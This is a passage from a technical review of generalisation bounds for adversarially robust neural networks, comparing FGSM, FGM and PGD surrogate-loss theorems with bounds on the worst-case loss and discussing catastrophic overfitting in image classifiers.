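$$\|g-g'\|_2\le e^2P\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left[u_i+\|x\|_2\left(\prod_{j=1}^{i}\|W_j\|_2\right)\sum_{j=1}^{i}u_j\right].$$

The single uᵢ in the brackets comes from the changed matrix. The rest comes from the changed slopes. It includes the product of the first i norms because those layers can amplify a disturbance by that much before it reaches layer i.

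Now suppose that every uᵢ is at most u, and let S be the sum of the partial products ‖W₁‖₂⋯‖Wᵢ‖₂ over all layers. The right-hand side is then at most e²PLu(1 + BS). Multiplying by 2ε/κ limits the distance between the perturbations, and multiplying by P limits the effect on the scores. Together with the change in the network itself, the scores move by at most

$$LuP\left[e(B+\varepsilon)+2e^2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,P(1+BS)\right].$$

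Apart from constants, this gives the factor 1 + (ε/κ)PS in the theorem, where PS is β̄, the upper bound on the smoothness constant. P appears twice in the attack's contribution because the noise first changes the gradient, and the network then amplifies the resulting change in the input.

The last step is to choose the noise level. If the noise in every weight has standard deviation ξ and the layers have width h, then with probability at least 1/2, every layer's noise has spectral norm at most ξ√(2h log(4hL)), which is about 94.5ξ for h = 512 and L = 3. ξ must be small enough to keep the change in the scores below a quarter of the margin threshold γ, so it is inversely proportional to 1 + (ε/κ)PS. The KL term is proportional to 1/ξ², so it grows with the square of that factor.

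### The cost of a smaller κ

The bound divides the KL term by the sample size n and takes the square root. The complexity term is therefore proportional to the factor itself, so n must grow with the square of the factor to keep the term constant.

If a network has three layers, each with spectral norm 1, and ε = 0.5, then P = 1 and S = 3, so the factor is 1 + 1.5/κ. The last column of the table gives the number of training examples needed, as a multiple of the number that a factor of 1 would require. It omits logarithmic terms and the smaller effect of replacing B with B + ε.

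| κ | Factor | Relative amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 256 |
| 0.01 | 151 | 22,801 |
| 0.001 | 1,501 | 2,253,001 |

Reducing κ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the theorem's data requirement 89-fold, and a further reduction to 0.001 raises it another 99-fold. If 50,000 examples were enough at κ = 0.1, keeping the same guarantee would take about 4.5 million at κ = 0.01 and 440 million at κ = 0.001. A network with small gradients may still generalise well with less data.

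Xiao and colleagues make the same objection to Gao and Wang's FGSM bound, which becomes unbounded as κ approaches zero.

The table starts at κ = 1 because κ cannot be larger in this example. The loss changes no faster than the scores, and the scores change at most P times as fast as the input, so no loss gradient is longer than P. Rescaling the loss does not change the ratio β/κ, because multiplying the loss by 10 makes every gradient ten times as long and also makes the gradient change ten times as fast.

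The limit κ ≤ P also affects the advice to keep spectral norms small. Farnia and colleagues conclude that the adversarial part of the bound vanishes when the norms are small enough, but shrinking the norms also forces κ down, so P/κ never falls below 1. Their proof has 1/B + S where the theorem has only S. Dropping 1/B makes little difference when the spectral norms are around 1 or larger, but it matters when they are small. With 1/B restored, the attack adds at least ε/B to the factor, however small the norms become.

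With n = 50,000 training examples, the theorem can suggest which properties of a network matter, but its bound is too large to guarantee an error rate. Suppose that the three-layer network has width 512 and weight matrices of rank 1, which is the most favourable case, and let B = 1 and γ = 1. With the constants in the proof, the complexity term at κ = 0.1 is more than 200,000, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even without an attacker, the bound is about 130, so κ is not the only reason it is too large.

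### Several gradient steps

The PGD attack, which Farnia and colleagues call PGM, takes r steps of length α. Each step divides by the norm of a new gradient, so the lower bound κ enters the proof r times.

After one step, the attacks on f and f′ have reached slightly different points. Their next gradients differ because the weights differ, and also because the points do. The difference in points changes the gradient by at most β̄ times the distance between them, and the next step multiplies this by 2α/κ. In the published proof, each step therefore multiplies the existing distance by

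$$\rho=\frac{2\alpha\bar\beta}{\kappa}$$

and adds a new discrepancy from the weights. The theorem for PGD accordingly replaces the ε/κ of the FGM theorem with

$$\frac{\alpha}{\kappa}\left(1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots+\rho^{r-1}\right).$$

If ρ is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − ρ), regardless of the number of attack steps. If ρ is above 1, the sum grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ρ = 3 and 15 steps, it is about 7.2 million, and the data requirement grows with the square of the sum. For 15 steps and ρ well above 1, a tenfold fall in κ multiplies the expression by nearly 10¹⁵, because κ appears once in front of the sum and 14 times in its largest term.

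The CIFAR-10 experiments used 15 steps of length 2ε/15, or about 0.325 for ε ≈ 2.44. For a three-layer network with all spectral norms equal to 1, β̄ is 3 and κ is at most 1, so ρ is at least 1.95. The sum is then at least 24,000, even if the gradients are as large as such a network allows.

The published proof also leaves out a term. PGD adds each step to the accumulated perturbation, so the distance between the perturbations for f and f′ before a step carries over into the next one, but the proof includes only the difference between the new steps. If the loss gradient is the same at every input, all 15 steps point the same way and PGD ends exactly where FGM does, so the distance can be as large as ε‖g − g′‖₂/κ. With β = 0, however, the proof's inequality limits it to 2α‖g − g′‖₂/κ, which is about 0.27 times as much.

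With the missing term restored, each step multiplies the existing distance by up to 1 + ρ instead of ρ. For ρ = 3, the sum over 15 steps rises from 7.2 million to about 358 million. The correction also matters when ρ is small, because the distance can now grow at every step. For ρ = 0.1, the sum rises from about 1.1 to about 32.

Taking more, shorter steps does not remove the problem. If the step length is 2ε/r, then (1 + ρ)ʳ approaches exp(4εβ̄/κ) as r increases. The corrected bound can therefore grow exponentially in 1/κ, whereas the FGM bound grows only in proportion to 1/κ.

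These huge numbers come from the proof rather than the attack, since two permitted perturbations are never more than 2ε apart. They also do not undermine the accuracy gains from spectral normalisation, which Farnia and colleagues measured by testing the networks directly.

### Why the sign step needs a stronger condition

The lemma with constant 2/κ holds for any norm, but it does not cover FGSM, because FGSM takes the sign of each gradient coordinate instead of dividing the gradient by its norm. For the gradient (1, 0.000001), dividing by the sup norm and multiplying by ε gives (ε, 0.000001ε), while FGSM gives (ε, ε). The proof works under the Euclidean norm because the corresponding attack does divide the gradient by its norm.

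If the second coordinate of the earlier example gradient, (1, 0.001), changes sign, the FGSM perturbation jumps by 2ε while the gradient's Euclidean length stays the same. The jump is the same size however small that coordinate is, so no constant multiple of the change in the gradient can bound the change in the perturbation.

The FGSM loss can jump as well. Suppose that near x = (0, 0) the loss is

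$$1+x_1+\theta x_2+x_1x_2,$$

where θ is again a weight, and let ε = 0.5. If θ is 0.000001, FGSM moves the input to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is about 1.75. If θ is −0.000001, FGSM moves it to (0.5, −0.5), where the loss is about 1.25. The gradient is (1 + x₂, θ + x₁), and its first coordinate is at least 0.5 at every permitted input. A Euclidean lower bound of κ = 0.5 therefore holds everywhere the attacker can go, and the FGSM loss still changes by 0.5 when θ changes sign. The worst-case loss stays at about 1.75.

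The argument does work if every coordinate of both gradients has size at least κ. A coordinate must then change by at least 2κ before its sign can flip, so

$$|\operatorname{sign}(g_i)-\operatorname{sign}(g'_i)|\le\frac{|g_i-g'_i|}{\kappa}.$$

Squaring and summing over the coordinates shows that the FGSM perturbation changes by at most ε‖g − g′‖₂/κ, as in the Euclidean case. If the noise changes every coordinate of the gradient by less than 2κ, the perturbation stays the same.

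Xiao and colleagues write Gao and Wang's condition as |∇ℓ(f(x), y)| ≥ κ, which again does not specify the norm. If the condition refers to the gradient's length, proving the bound requires some other way to control the sign flips. If it refers to each coordinate, the comparison of nearby networks is valid, but only for networks in which every input coordinate always has a non-negligible effect on the loss.

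## The case for bounding the worst-case loss directly

In *On the generalization analysis of adversarial learning* (2022), Waleed Mustafa, Yunwen Lei and Marius Kloft criticise the surrogate theorems for assuming that the learner knows the attack in advance. Developers choose the attack they train a network against, but someone may later try a different one. Mustafa and colleagues call the assumptions of Farnia and colleagues and of Gao and Wang "unrealistic", but they go on to criticise only the assumption of a known attack, not the gradient lower bound κ.

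Xiao and colleagues object to κ because the bound grows as κ tends to zero, and they criticise Gao and Wang's condition as a strong one that may not hold in practice. They also object to replacing the worst-case loss with the FGSM loss. The robust generalisation gap is the difference between two averages of the worst-case loss, so they argue that a theorem about the FGSM loss cannot guarantee anything about the gap.

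The objection to the changed loss doesn't depend on κ. A proof that κ = 1 for every network in use would remove the problem with the gradient condition, but the theorem would still be about an attacker who takes exactly one step. Xiao, Sun and Luo, in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023), add that testers no longer rely on single attacks. AutoAttack, a common test of robustness, combines four attacks to get closer to the true worst case.

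Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) had already made a similar criticism of the surrogates used by Khim and Loh and by Yin and colleagues, although those surrogates bound the worst-case loss from above. In *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, they warned that a bound on a surrogate may not give a meaningful bound on the original loss.

### Comparing two networks at one shared input

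Proofs about the worst-case loss have to compare networks whose worst inputs may be far apart. Xiao and colleagues solve this problem with a short result they call the intermediate adversarial example lemma. It appeared in a 2022 preprint and then in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, so some papers that build on it predate the journal version.

Fix an input x with label y, and take two networks f and g. Write ℓ_f(x′) for the ordinary loss of f at a permitted input x′, and ℓ̃_f for the largest such loss. Define ℓ_g and ℓ̃_g in the same way. According to the lemma, some permitted input x̄ satisfies

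$$|\tilde\ell_f-\tilde\ell_g|\;\le\;|\ell_f(\bar x)-\ell_g(\bar x)|.$$

To prove it, suppose that ℓ̃_f is at least as large as ℓ̃_g; otherwise swap the names of the networks. Let x̄ be the worst input for f, so that ℓ_f(x̄) = ℓ̃_f. This input is also available to an attacker of g, so the loss of g there is at most the worst-case loss of g. In symbols, ℓ_g(x̄) ≤ ℓ̃_g, and therefore

$$0\;\le\;\tilde\ell_f-\tilde\ell_g\;\le\;\ell_f(\bar x)-\ell_g(\bar x).$$

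The proof needs a worst input to exist, and one always does if the loss is continuous and the permitted set is closed and bounded. The proof uses no gradients, so the loss may have kinks or points where the gradient is zero, and ReLU networks cause no difficulty.

Suppose the loss near x = 0 is 1 + θx + x², and let ε = 0.5. For θ = 0.001 the worst input is 0.5, and for θ = −0.001 it is −0.5. The two worst inputs are as far apart as the attack allows, yet both worst-case losses are 1.2505. At the shared input 0.5 the ordinary losses are 1.2505 and 1.2495, so the lemma's bound on the difference between the worst-case losses is 0.001, while the actual difference is zero.

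The lemma also fixes the counting argument for the functions f_w(x) = wx. Under attack, both functions can be compared at x̄, whose size is at most B + ε, so their weights must be within ζ/(B + ε) of each other instead of ζ/B. For M = 10, B = 1 and ζ = 0.1, an attack of size 0.3 raises the number of grid points from 100 to 130.

### Why the same step fails for FGSM

The proof depends on the inequality ℓ_g(x̄) ≤ ℓ̃_g, which holds because ℓ̃_g is a maximum over every permitted input. An FGSM or FGM loss is the loss at one computed input, and other inputs may well have a higher loss. If x̄ is the FGM input for f, g can have a higher loss at x̄ than at its own FGM input.

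This happens in the earlier example with the cubic loss 1 + θx + x³ and ε = 0.5. Let f have θ = 0.001 and g have θ = −0.001. The FGM input for f is 0.5, where g has a loss of 1.1245. This is well above g's own FGM loss of 0.8755.

No other choice of x̄ would help, because the ordinary losses of f and g differ by 0.002|x′|, which is at most 0.001 at any point the attacker can reach, while the FGM losses differ by 0.25. The lemma is therefore false for the FGM loss, and a proof about that loss needs another way to control the attacked input. Farnia and colleagues use κ to do this.

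Theorists introduced surrogates because the worst-case loss was hard to handle, but the worst-case loss is easier to work with than the surrogate when comparing two networks. The FGM bound still has the advantage that its training term can be evaluated exactly, while the worst-case loss remains hard to compute.

### From the lemma to deep networks

The shared input x̄ depends on both networks, including their last layers, so it still can't be treated as fixed in a proof that covers the outputs of one layer at a time. Xiao and colleagues cover the weights instead. For each layer, they choose a finite grid of matrices such that every permitted W_j is within δ_j of a grid matrix in Frobenius norm. They then replace a network's layers with grid matrices one by one.

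Suppose that the Frobenius norm of layer j is at most M_j and that the activation never stretches distances and sends 0 to 0. Under a Euclidean attack, the signal that reaches layer j has length at most (B + ε)M₁⋯M_{j−1}. Replacing W_j changes that layer's output by at most δ_j times this length, and the later layers amplify the change by at most M_{j+1}⋯M_L. Replacing all the layers therefore moves the network's output by at most

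$$(B+\varepsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{L}\delta_j\prod_{k\ne j}M_k.$$

This estimate holds at every permitted input, including x̄, wherever it lies. With two layers, each of norm at most 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.5, the output changes by at most 3(δ₁ + δ₂), so setting both spacings to 1/60 keeps the change to at most 0.1.

The logarithm of the number of grid networks is roughly the number of weights times a logarithmic factor. Dudley's integral then gives, for a loss that is 1-Lipschitz in the network's output,

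$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\;\le\;\mathcal O\!\left(\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{L\log L}\;\prod_{j=1}^{L}M_j}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where h is the largest layer width, counting the input as a layer. The attack appears only in B + ε.

For sup-norm attacks, B becomes the largest absolute pixel value and the bound gains a factor of √d, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. This factor appears because the bound measures the weights in a Euclidean-type norm and the attack in the sup norm. Xiao and colleagues avoid it by limiting the sum of absolute weights in each row, but in their experiments the product of those norms was larger than the product of Frobenius norms.

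They also prove a lower bound. For some activation function and some dataset, the complexity of the worst-case scores is at least of order

$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{j=1}^{L}M_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof uses the identity as the activation. The first layer computes a single linear score, and each later layer multiplies it by M_j, so the class contains every linear classifier whose weights have Euclidean length at most M₁⋯M_L. The lower bound for linear classifiers then applies.

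The upper and lower bounds depend in the same way on the sample size, the attack and the product of norms, but differently on the size of the network. For a network with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of width 512 and one output (about 1.84 million weights), the more exact form of the upper bound is about 2,000 times the lower bound, ignoring constants. The lower bound uses linear networks, so it leaves open whether ReLU networks have a smaller complexity.

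### Reducing the cost of the cover

For linear classifiers the uncertainty is much smaller. Awasthi and colleagues extended the result of Yin and colleagues from sup-norm attacks to attacks in any r-norm. If the weights satisfy ‖w‖_p ≤ W, the attack adds at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\!\left(d^{\,1-\frac1r-\frac1p},\,1\right)$$

to the Rademacher complexity. Their lower bound implies that the resulting total is never more than about 2.4 times too large. A Euclidean attack on weights with a Euclidean limit has exponent 0, so the number of input coordinates doesn't matter. A sup-norm attack on the same weights has exponent 1/2, which gives the √d that Yin and colleagues found.

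Awasthi and colleagues also bounded the worst-case loss for networks with one hidden layer. As Xiao and colleagues restate it, the bound has the order

$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\sqrt{hd}\,\sqrt{\log n}\;M_1M_2}{\sqrt n}.$$

The weight cover gives the same expression without the √(log n) factor, which makes it about 3.3 times smaller for 50,000 examples. A second bound by Awasthi and colleagues does not depend explicitly on width, but it needs further assumptions about ReLU networks and uses a data-dependent quantity they call the ε-adversarial growth function.

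Mustafa and colleagues cover the attacks as well as the weights. They replace the infinite set of perturbations with a finite grid and treat each pairing of a training example with a grid perturbation as an extra example. This removes the maximum over perturbations, so existing covering bounds for networks without an attacker apply to the enlarged dataset.

A grid with ten values for each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image gives 10³⁰⁷² perturbations per image, but the bound depends only on the square root of the logarithm of the dataset's size. For 50,000 images, that quantity is about 3.3 without the perturbations and 84 with them. The main drawback of this method is that the quantity grows like √d, where d is the number of coordinates per image.

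Bounding the worst-case loss directly requires an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the perturbation, whereas κ is a lower limit. A network with bounded weights satisfies this condition automatically. The upper limit enters the bound only inside a logarithm, so increasing it tenfold has little effect, while the FGM bound depends on 1/κ directly.

Covering the perturbations also works for attacks other than small additions to the pixels. Mustafa and colleagues treat rotations and shears of an image, which are described by a 2 × 2 matrix, so four numbers replace 3,072 coordinates under the square root. For suitable smooth losses, they also prove that the gap shrinks roughly as 1/n, instead of 1/√n, when the worst-case training loss is exactly zero. With their smooth margin loss, this requires every training image to keep a fixed positive margin under the worst attack.

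*Bridging the Gap*, which Xiao, Ruoyu Sun, Qi Long and Weijie Su presented at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2024, aims to remove the dependence on the number of weights. Its bound on the robust generalisation gap is

$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{\tilde B\prod_{i=1}^{L}s_i}{\sqrt n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{a_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}\right),$$

where B̃ is the greatest Euclidean length of an attacked input, s_i limits the spectral norm of layer i, and a_i limits the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The notation Õ hides logarithms, and the formula assumes a 1-Lipschitz loss and activations. With B in place of B̃, it becomes the bound for networks without an attacker in the first version of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's 2017 paper.

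The saving comes from Maurey's sparsification lemma. A matrix whose absolute weights sum to a can be approximated by an average of k matrices that each have a single non-zero entry. The k needed depends on a, the input's norm and the desired accuracy, not on the number of weights. The width then appears explicitly only in logarithms, but it can still have a large effect through the ratio a_i/s_i, which is about 5,800 for a 512 × 512 matrix of random signs.

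One step in the published proof appears incomplete. For each input, the cover contains some matrix W′ that acts almost like W, but different inputs may need different choices of W′. The proof uses this property at the shared input x̄, which can depend on W′. Choosing W′ to suit x̄ may therefore change x̄, and the new x̄ may need a different W′. The weight cover avoids this circularity because one grid matrix works at every permitted input. Unless someone can supply the missing step, the weight-cover bound is safer to rely on, although it is larger.

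### A PAC-Bayes bound without κ

Xiao, Sun and Luo proved a bound like that of Farnia and colleagues, but without κ. They compare the two networks' margins instead of their scores, because they doubt that the difference in scores, with each network evaluated at its own attacked input, has a reasonable bound in general without extra assumptions.

Two inputs can give very different scores but the same margin. If the correct label scores 2 and its rival scores 1, the margin is 1, and it is still 1 if the scores are 5 and 4. Classification depends only on the margin, so a proof about error rates can ignore other differences in the scores.

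For a correct label i and a rival label j, let the robust margin be the smallest value of f(x′)ᵢ − f(x′)ⱼ over all permitted inputs. This is a minimum of a single number, so the lemma about maxima applies with the signs reversed. The earlier limit on how far noise in the weights can move the scores without an attacker therefore carries over to the robust margin. The only changes are B + ε in place of B and an extra factor 2, because a margin is a difference between two scores. The rest of the PAC-Bayes proof then goes through. With probability at least 1 − η, every ReLU network in the class satisfies

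$$E^{\mathrm{rob}}_0(f)\le\hat E^{\mathrm{rob}}_\gamma(f)+\mathcal O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\log(Lh)\,\Phi_0(f)+\log\frac{Ln}{\eta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right),$$

$$\Phi_0(f)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

Here E^rob is the margin error under the worst permitted attack, and Ê^rob is its training version.

Φ₀ is the complexity term of Farnia and colleagues without the part that contains ε/κ. In the earlier three-layer example, that part raised the data requirement 256-fold at κ = 0.1. The direct bound has no such factor and holds against a stronger attacker.

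This does not always make the whole right-hand side smaller. The direct bound starts from the training error under the worst attack, which is at least as large as the training error under FGM. A network trained only against FGM might have a low FGM error and a high worst-case error, and the direct bound would then be the larger of the two, provided κ were not too small.

Xiao, Sun and Luo extend their theorem to permitted sets of any shape, provided that the attacked inputs have bounded length. They also extend it to a simple form of ResNet, a network that adds each layer's input to its output. For the ResNet, each spectral norm in the product increases by 1.

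The table compares the direct bounds for networks with hidden layers. The last column omits logarithms, the input length and the product of layer norms. These norms are Frobenius for the weight cover and spectral for the three bounds below it. "Norm ratios" means a term built from another norm of each layer divided by that layer's spectral norm.

| Bound | Hidden layers | Main additional factor |
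|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | One | √(hd) |
| Xiao and colleagues, weight cover | Any number | h√L |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Any number | L√d and norm ratios |
| *Bridging the Gap* | Any number | Norm ratios |
| Xiao, Sun and Luo | Any number | L√h and norm ratios |

### How large the bounds are in practice

Xiao, Sun and Luo evaluated their bound for VGG-19 networks on three image datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has images like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. They trained one set of networks without attacks and another with adversarial training.

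| Dataset | Gap, no attack | Bound, no attack | Robust gap | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 9.67% | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 51.41% | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | 3.41 × 10¹¹ | 78.82% | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

These bounds shrink like 1/√n, so reducing the robust bound for CIFAR-10 to 1, the largest possible error rate, would take about 1.8 × 10²⁶ training images if the network's norms and margins stayed the same.

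Very large bounds might still explain why some networks generalise worse than others. Xiao, Sun and Luo argue that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds are mathematical artefacts and that the larger norms of adversarially trained networks probably account for much of the wider generalisation gap. Both bounds increase from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, as do the measured gaps.

The comparison between ordinary and adversarial training is less convincing, because MNIST has the largest relative increase in the gap but the smallest in the bound. Its robust gap is 8.6 times its ordinary gap, while its robust bound is only 2.4 times its ordinary bound. On CIFAR-100, the robust gap is 3.3 times the ordinary gap, and the robust bound is 49 times the ordinary bound.

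Xiao and colleagues studied the norms more closely in 88 VGG models. They multiplied the Frobenius norms of all the layers and divided the product by the network's margin, taken as the fifth percentile over the training images. The result was consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, mostly because the norms were larger and only modestly because the margins were smaller.

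Xiao and colleagues then used VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 to separate the effect of the weights from that of the attack. Without attacks at test time, the generalisation gap was 10.45 percentage points after ordinary training and 26.34 after adversarial training, an increase they attribute to the adversarially trained network's larger weights. Attacking that network widened the gap to 58.90 points, which they attribute to the factors in the bound that do not depend on training, particularly ε.

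The explanation for the second increase is weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the brightest pixel is 1, an attack of 8/255 makes B + ε about 3% larger than B, but the gap more than doubles. The robust bound also has a width factor that the ordinary bound lacks, but that factor comes from covering the weights and may not reflect any property of the networks themselves.

If large norms cause poor generalisation, shrinking them should help. Xiao and colleagues tested this with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. They raised its strength from their usual 0.0005 to values between 0.001 and 0.009. The robust gap narrowed and was smallest between about 0.003 and 0.007, but the training error rose. At 0.006 and above, the fifth-percentile margin was negative, so at least 5% of attacked training images were misclassified. At 0.009 the gap was zero, but only because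 the network had learned nothing. Its training and test error both reached 90%, the rate for random guessing among ten classes.

The smallest weight-norm product that Xiao and colleagues report for adversarial training is 6.01 × 10¹², at a weight decay of 0.004. This is about three times the 1.90 × 10¹² they report for ordinary training. They suggest that networks with small weights may be unable to fit attacked training images at all, but they present this as a hypothesis that needs larger experiments.

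Dividing 6.01 × 10¹² by the square root of 50,000 gives about 2.7 × 10¹⁰, before including the input length, the width or the depth. A tighter cover could remove the width and depth factors but would still leave this number far above 1. The lower bound contains the same product of norms, so a theorem that uses only those norms and holds for every activation function cannot avoid that product. An informative bound for these networks would have to use some other property of the trained weights or the data.

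## What a bound on the FGSM loss says about the worst case

The FGSM input x_F is one of the inputs that an attacker may use, so the FGSM loss never exceeds the worst-case loss:

$$\ell(f(x_{\mathrm F}),y)\;\le\;\tilde\ell(f(x),y).$$

A high FGSM loss proves that a network is vulnerable, but a low one does not by itself rule out vulnerability, because some other permitted input may cause a much higher loss. For the same reason, a generalisation theorem that gives an upper bound on R_F(f), the expected FGSM loss on new examples, does not by itself bound the expected worst-case loss R̃(f), which may be much larger.

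The generalisation gap is affected too, although here the error can go either way. Let s(f) = R̃(f) − R_F(f) be the average shortfall of FGSM on new examples, and let s_n(f) be its average shortfall on the training sample. Then

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\;=\;\big[R_{\mathrm F}(f)-R_{\mathrm F,n}(f)\big]+\big[s(f)-s_n(f)\big].$$

The worst-case loss is never lower than the FGSM loss, but the difference between them can be larger on either the training set or new examples. Suppose the FGSM loss averages 0.5 in training and 0.6 on new examples, a gap of 0.1. If the worst-case loss averages 0.6 in training and 1.4 on new examples, the robust gap is 0.8. If it averages 1.4 on both, the robust gap is zero, even though the network does badly on both.

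### Surrogates that lie above the worst case

Some theorists chose surrogate losses that are at least as large as the worst-case loss for every network and example. Any upper bound on the expected value of such a surrogate is also an upper bound on R̃(f).

Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, built such a surrogate for deep binary classifiers. Their tree transformation lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each path from the first hidden layer to the output. A real attacker has to use one perturbation for all the paths, so it can't do better.

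In a network with one input and two hidden units that both compute max(x, 0), with output weights 2 and −1, the output for positive x is 2x − x = x. If the correct label is +1, x = 1 and ε = 0.3, the worst input is 0.7, where the margin is also 0.7. The tree transformation uses 0.7 on the path with weight 2 and 1.3 on the path with weight −1, which gives a margin of 1.4 − 1.3 = 0.1. The logistic loss is 0.403 at the true worst input and 0.644 under the tree transformation. FGSM finds the worst input in this example, so its loss is also 0.403.

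The tree loss takes little compute, because each unit needs only two values, one for each direction in which the attacker might want to push it. But it can be very loose. Under a sup-norm attack, it can lower the margin by as much as ε times the product of every layer's largest row sum of absolute weights. In the example, this is 0.3 × 1 × 3 = 0.9. For ten layers with row sums of 2 and ε = 8/255, it is about 32, so a network could look very vulnerable under the tree loss while being quite robust.

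Yin and colleagues required their surrogate to lie above the adversarial loss and to be computable in polynomial time. The semidefinite relaxation they adopted meets both requirements, but only for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their version subtracts the same amount from every image's margin, because that amount depends only on the weights and ε. The amount must therefore be large enough for the most vulnerable input, even when the image is far from that input. But their theorem bounds the probability that a new image has any adversarial example within ε.

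Neither surrogate gives a useful bound on the robust gap. The theorems start from the surrogate's training loss, and we cannot replace it with the worst-case training loss because the surrogate's is at least as large. Suppose the surrogate training error is 40%, the worst-case training error is 5% and the complexity term adds 10 points. The robust test error is then at most 50%, so the gap is at most 45 points, and 35 of those come from the difference between the surrogate and worst-case training errors.

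None of the tree, semidefinite and FGSM losses can bound the robust gap, so *Bridging the Gap* puts them in one category. This grouping obscures an important difference, because only the tree and semidefinite losses bound the robust risk. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless call the FGSM loss "more meaningful" than the other two, presumably because it is closer to what developers minimise in adversarial training.

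### What smoothness adds

To say anything about the worst case, an FGSM theorem needs an upper limit on the shortfall. Smoothness provides one. Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has Lipschitz constant β, and let g be the gradient at the unperturbed x. With the network and label fixed, write ℓ(x) for the loss. For every perturbation δ,

$$\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}g\big|\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

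Apply this to the worst perturbation δ* and to the FGSM perturbation δ_F, and subtract:

$$\ell(x+\delta^*)-\ell(x+\delta_{\mathrm F})\;\le\;(\delta^*-\delta_{\mathrm F})^{\top}g+\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\|\delta^*\|_2^2+\|\delta_{\mathrm F}\|_2^2\big).$$

The first term on the right is never positive, because δ_F maximises δᵀg over the permitted perturbations. A sup-norm attack can move each of the d coordinates by at most ε, so both squared lengths are at most dε², and the shortfall is at most βdε². The same argument for FGM under a Euclidean attack gives a bound of βε².

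Since s(f) is at most βdε² and s_n(f) is at least zero, the robust gap satisfies

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\;\le\;R_{\mathrm F}(f)-R_{\mathrm F,n}(f)+\beta d\varepsilon^2 .$$

This argument connects the FGM loss to the worst case using an upper bound on β and does not need the gradient lower bound κ. It holds even at g = 0, because every permitted direction then maximises the linear approximation equally well.

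Smoothness alone cannot give a smaller limit. Let the loss near x = 0 be 1 + 0.001x − x|x|, for which β = 2, and let ε = 0.5. The gradient at zero is 0.001, so FGM moves the input to 0.5, where the loss is 0.7505. This is lower than the loss of 1 with no attack. The worst input is −0.5, with a loss of 1.2495. FGM therefore falls short of the worst-case loss by 0.499, just under the limit βε² = 0.5. Summing one such term per coordinate brings the FGSM shortfall just as close to its own limit.

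The extra term, βdε², would stay the same even if a better theorem or more training data reduced the bound on the FGSM gap to almost nothing. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the term is about 3.02β.

The size of the extra term in the transfer bound depends on β. A cross-entropy loss below log 2, about 0.693, guarantees a correct prediction, because the network then gives the correct label more than half of the probability. Even for an image with an FGSM loss of zero, the bound can guarantee a worst-case loss below log 2 only if β is below 0.23. Farnia and colleagues' formula for bounding β gives 3 for the earlier three-layer network with spectral norms of 1. The extra term is then about 9.1, whereas assigning equal probability to ten labels gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3. The true β may be far smaller than the formula allows, but ReLU networks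 generally have no finite β, because their gradients are discontinuous.

The argument also requires the attack and the theorem to use the same loss. Farnia and colleagues attack the smooth training loss but state their theorem for the margin error. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.01 at the FGM input and −0.01 at another permitted input. FGM then falls only slightly short of the worst case in training loss but misses the classification error entirely. The best linear attack may also differ between the two losses, because the gradient of cross-entropy combines the scores of all the labels, while the margin involves only two. Their theorem would therefore need a further step from loss to margin before smoothness could extend it to the worst case. Gao and Wang's theorem uses the loss that FGSM attacks, so it avoids this problem.

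### Catastrophic overfitting

In practice the shortfall can be about as large as possible. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested each with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

| Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
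| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Plain FGSM training produced a network that PGD could fool on every test image. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero during training, even on the training images.

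Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy against FGSM and PGD, a much stronger attack, during training. For the first 20-odd epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss, so the FGSM loss closely approximated the PGD loss. Around epoch 23, test accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The FGSM loss was then no longer a useful substitute for the PGD loss, though anyone watching only FGSM accuracy would have seen a large improvement.

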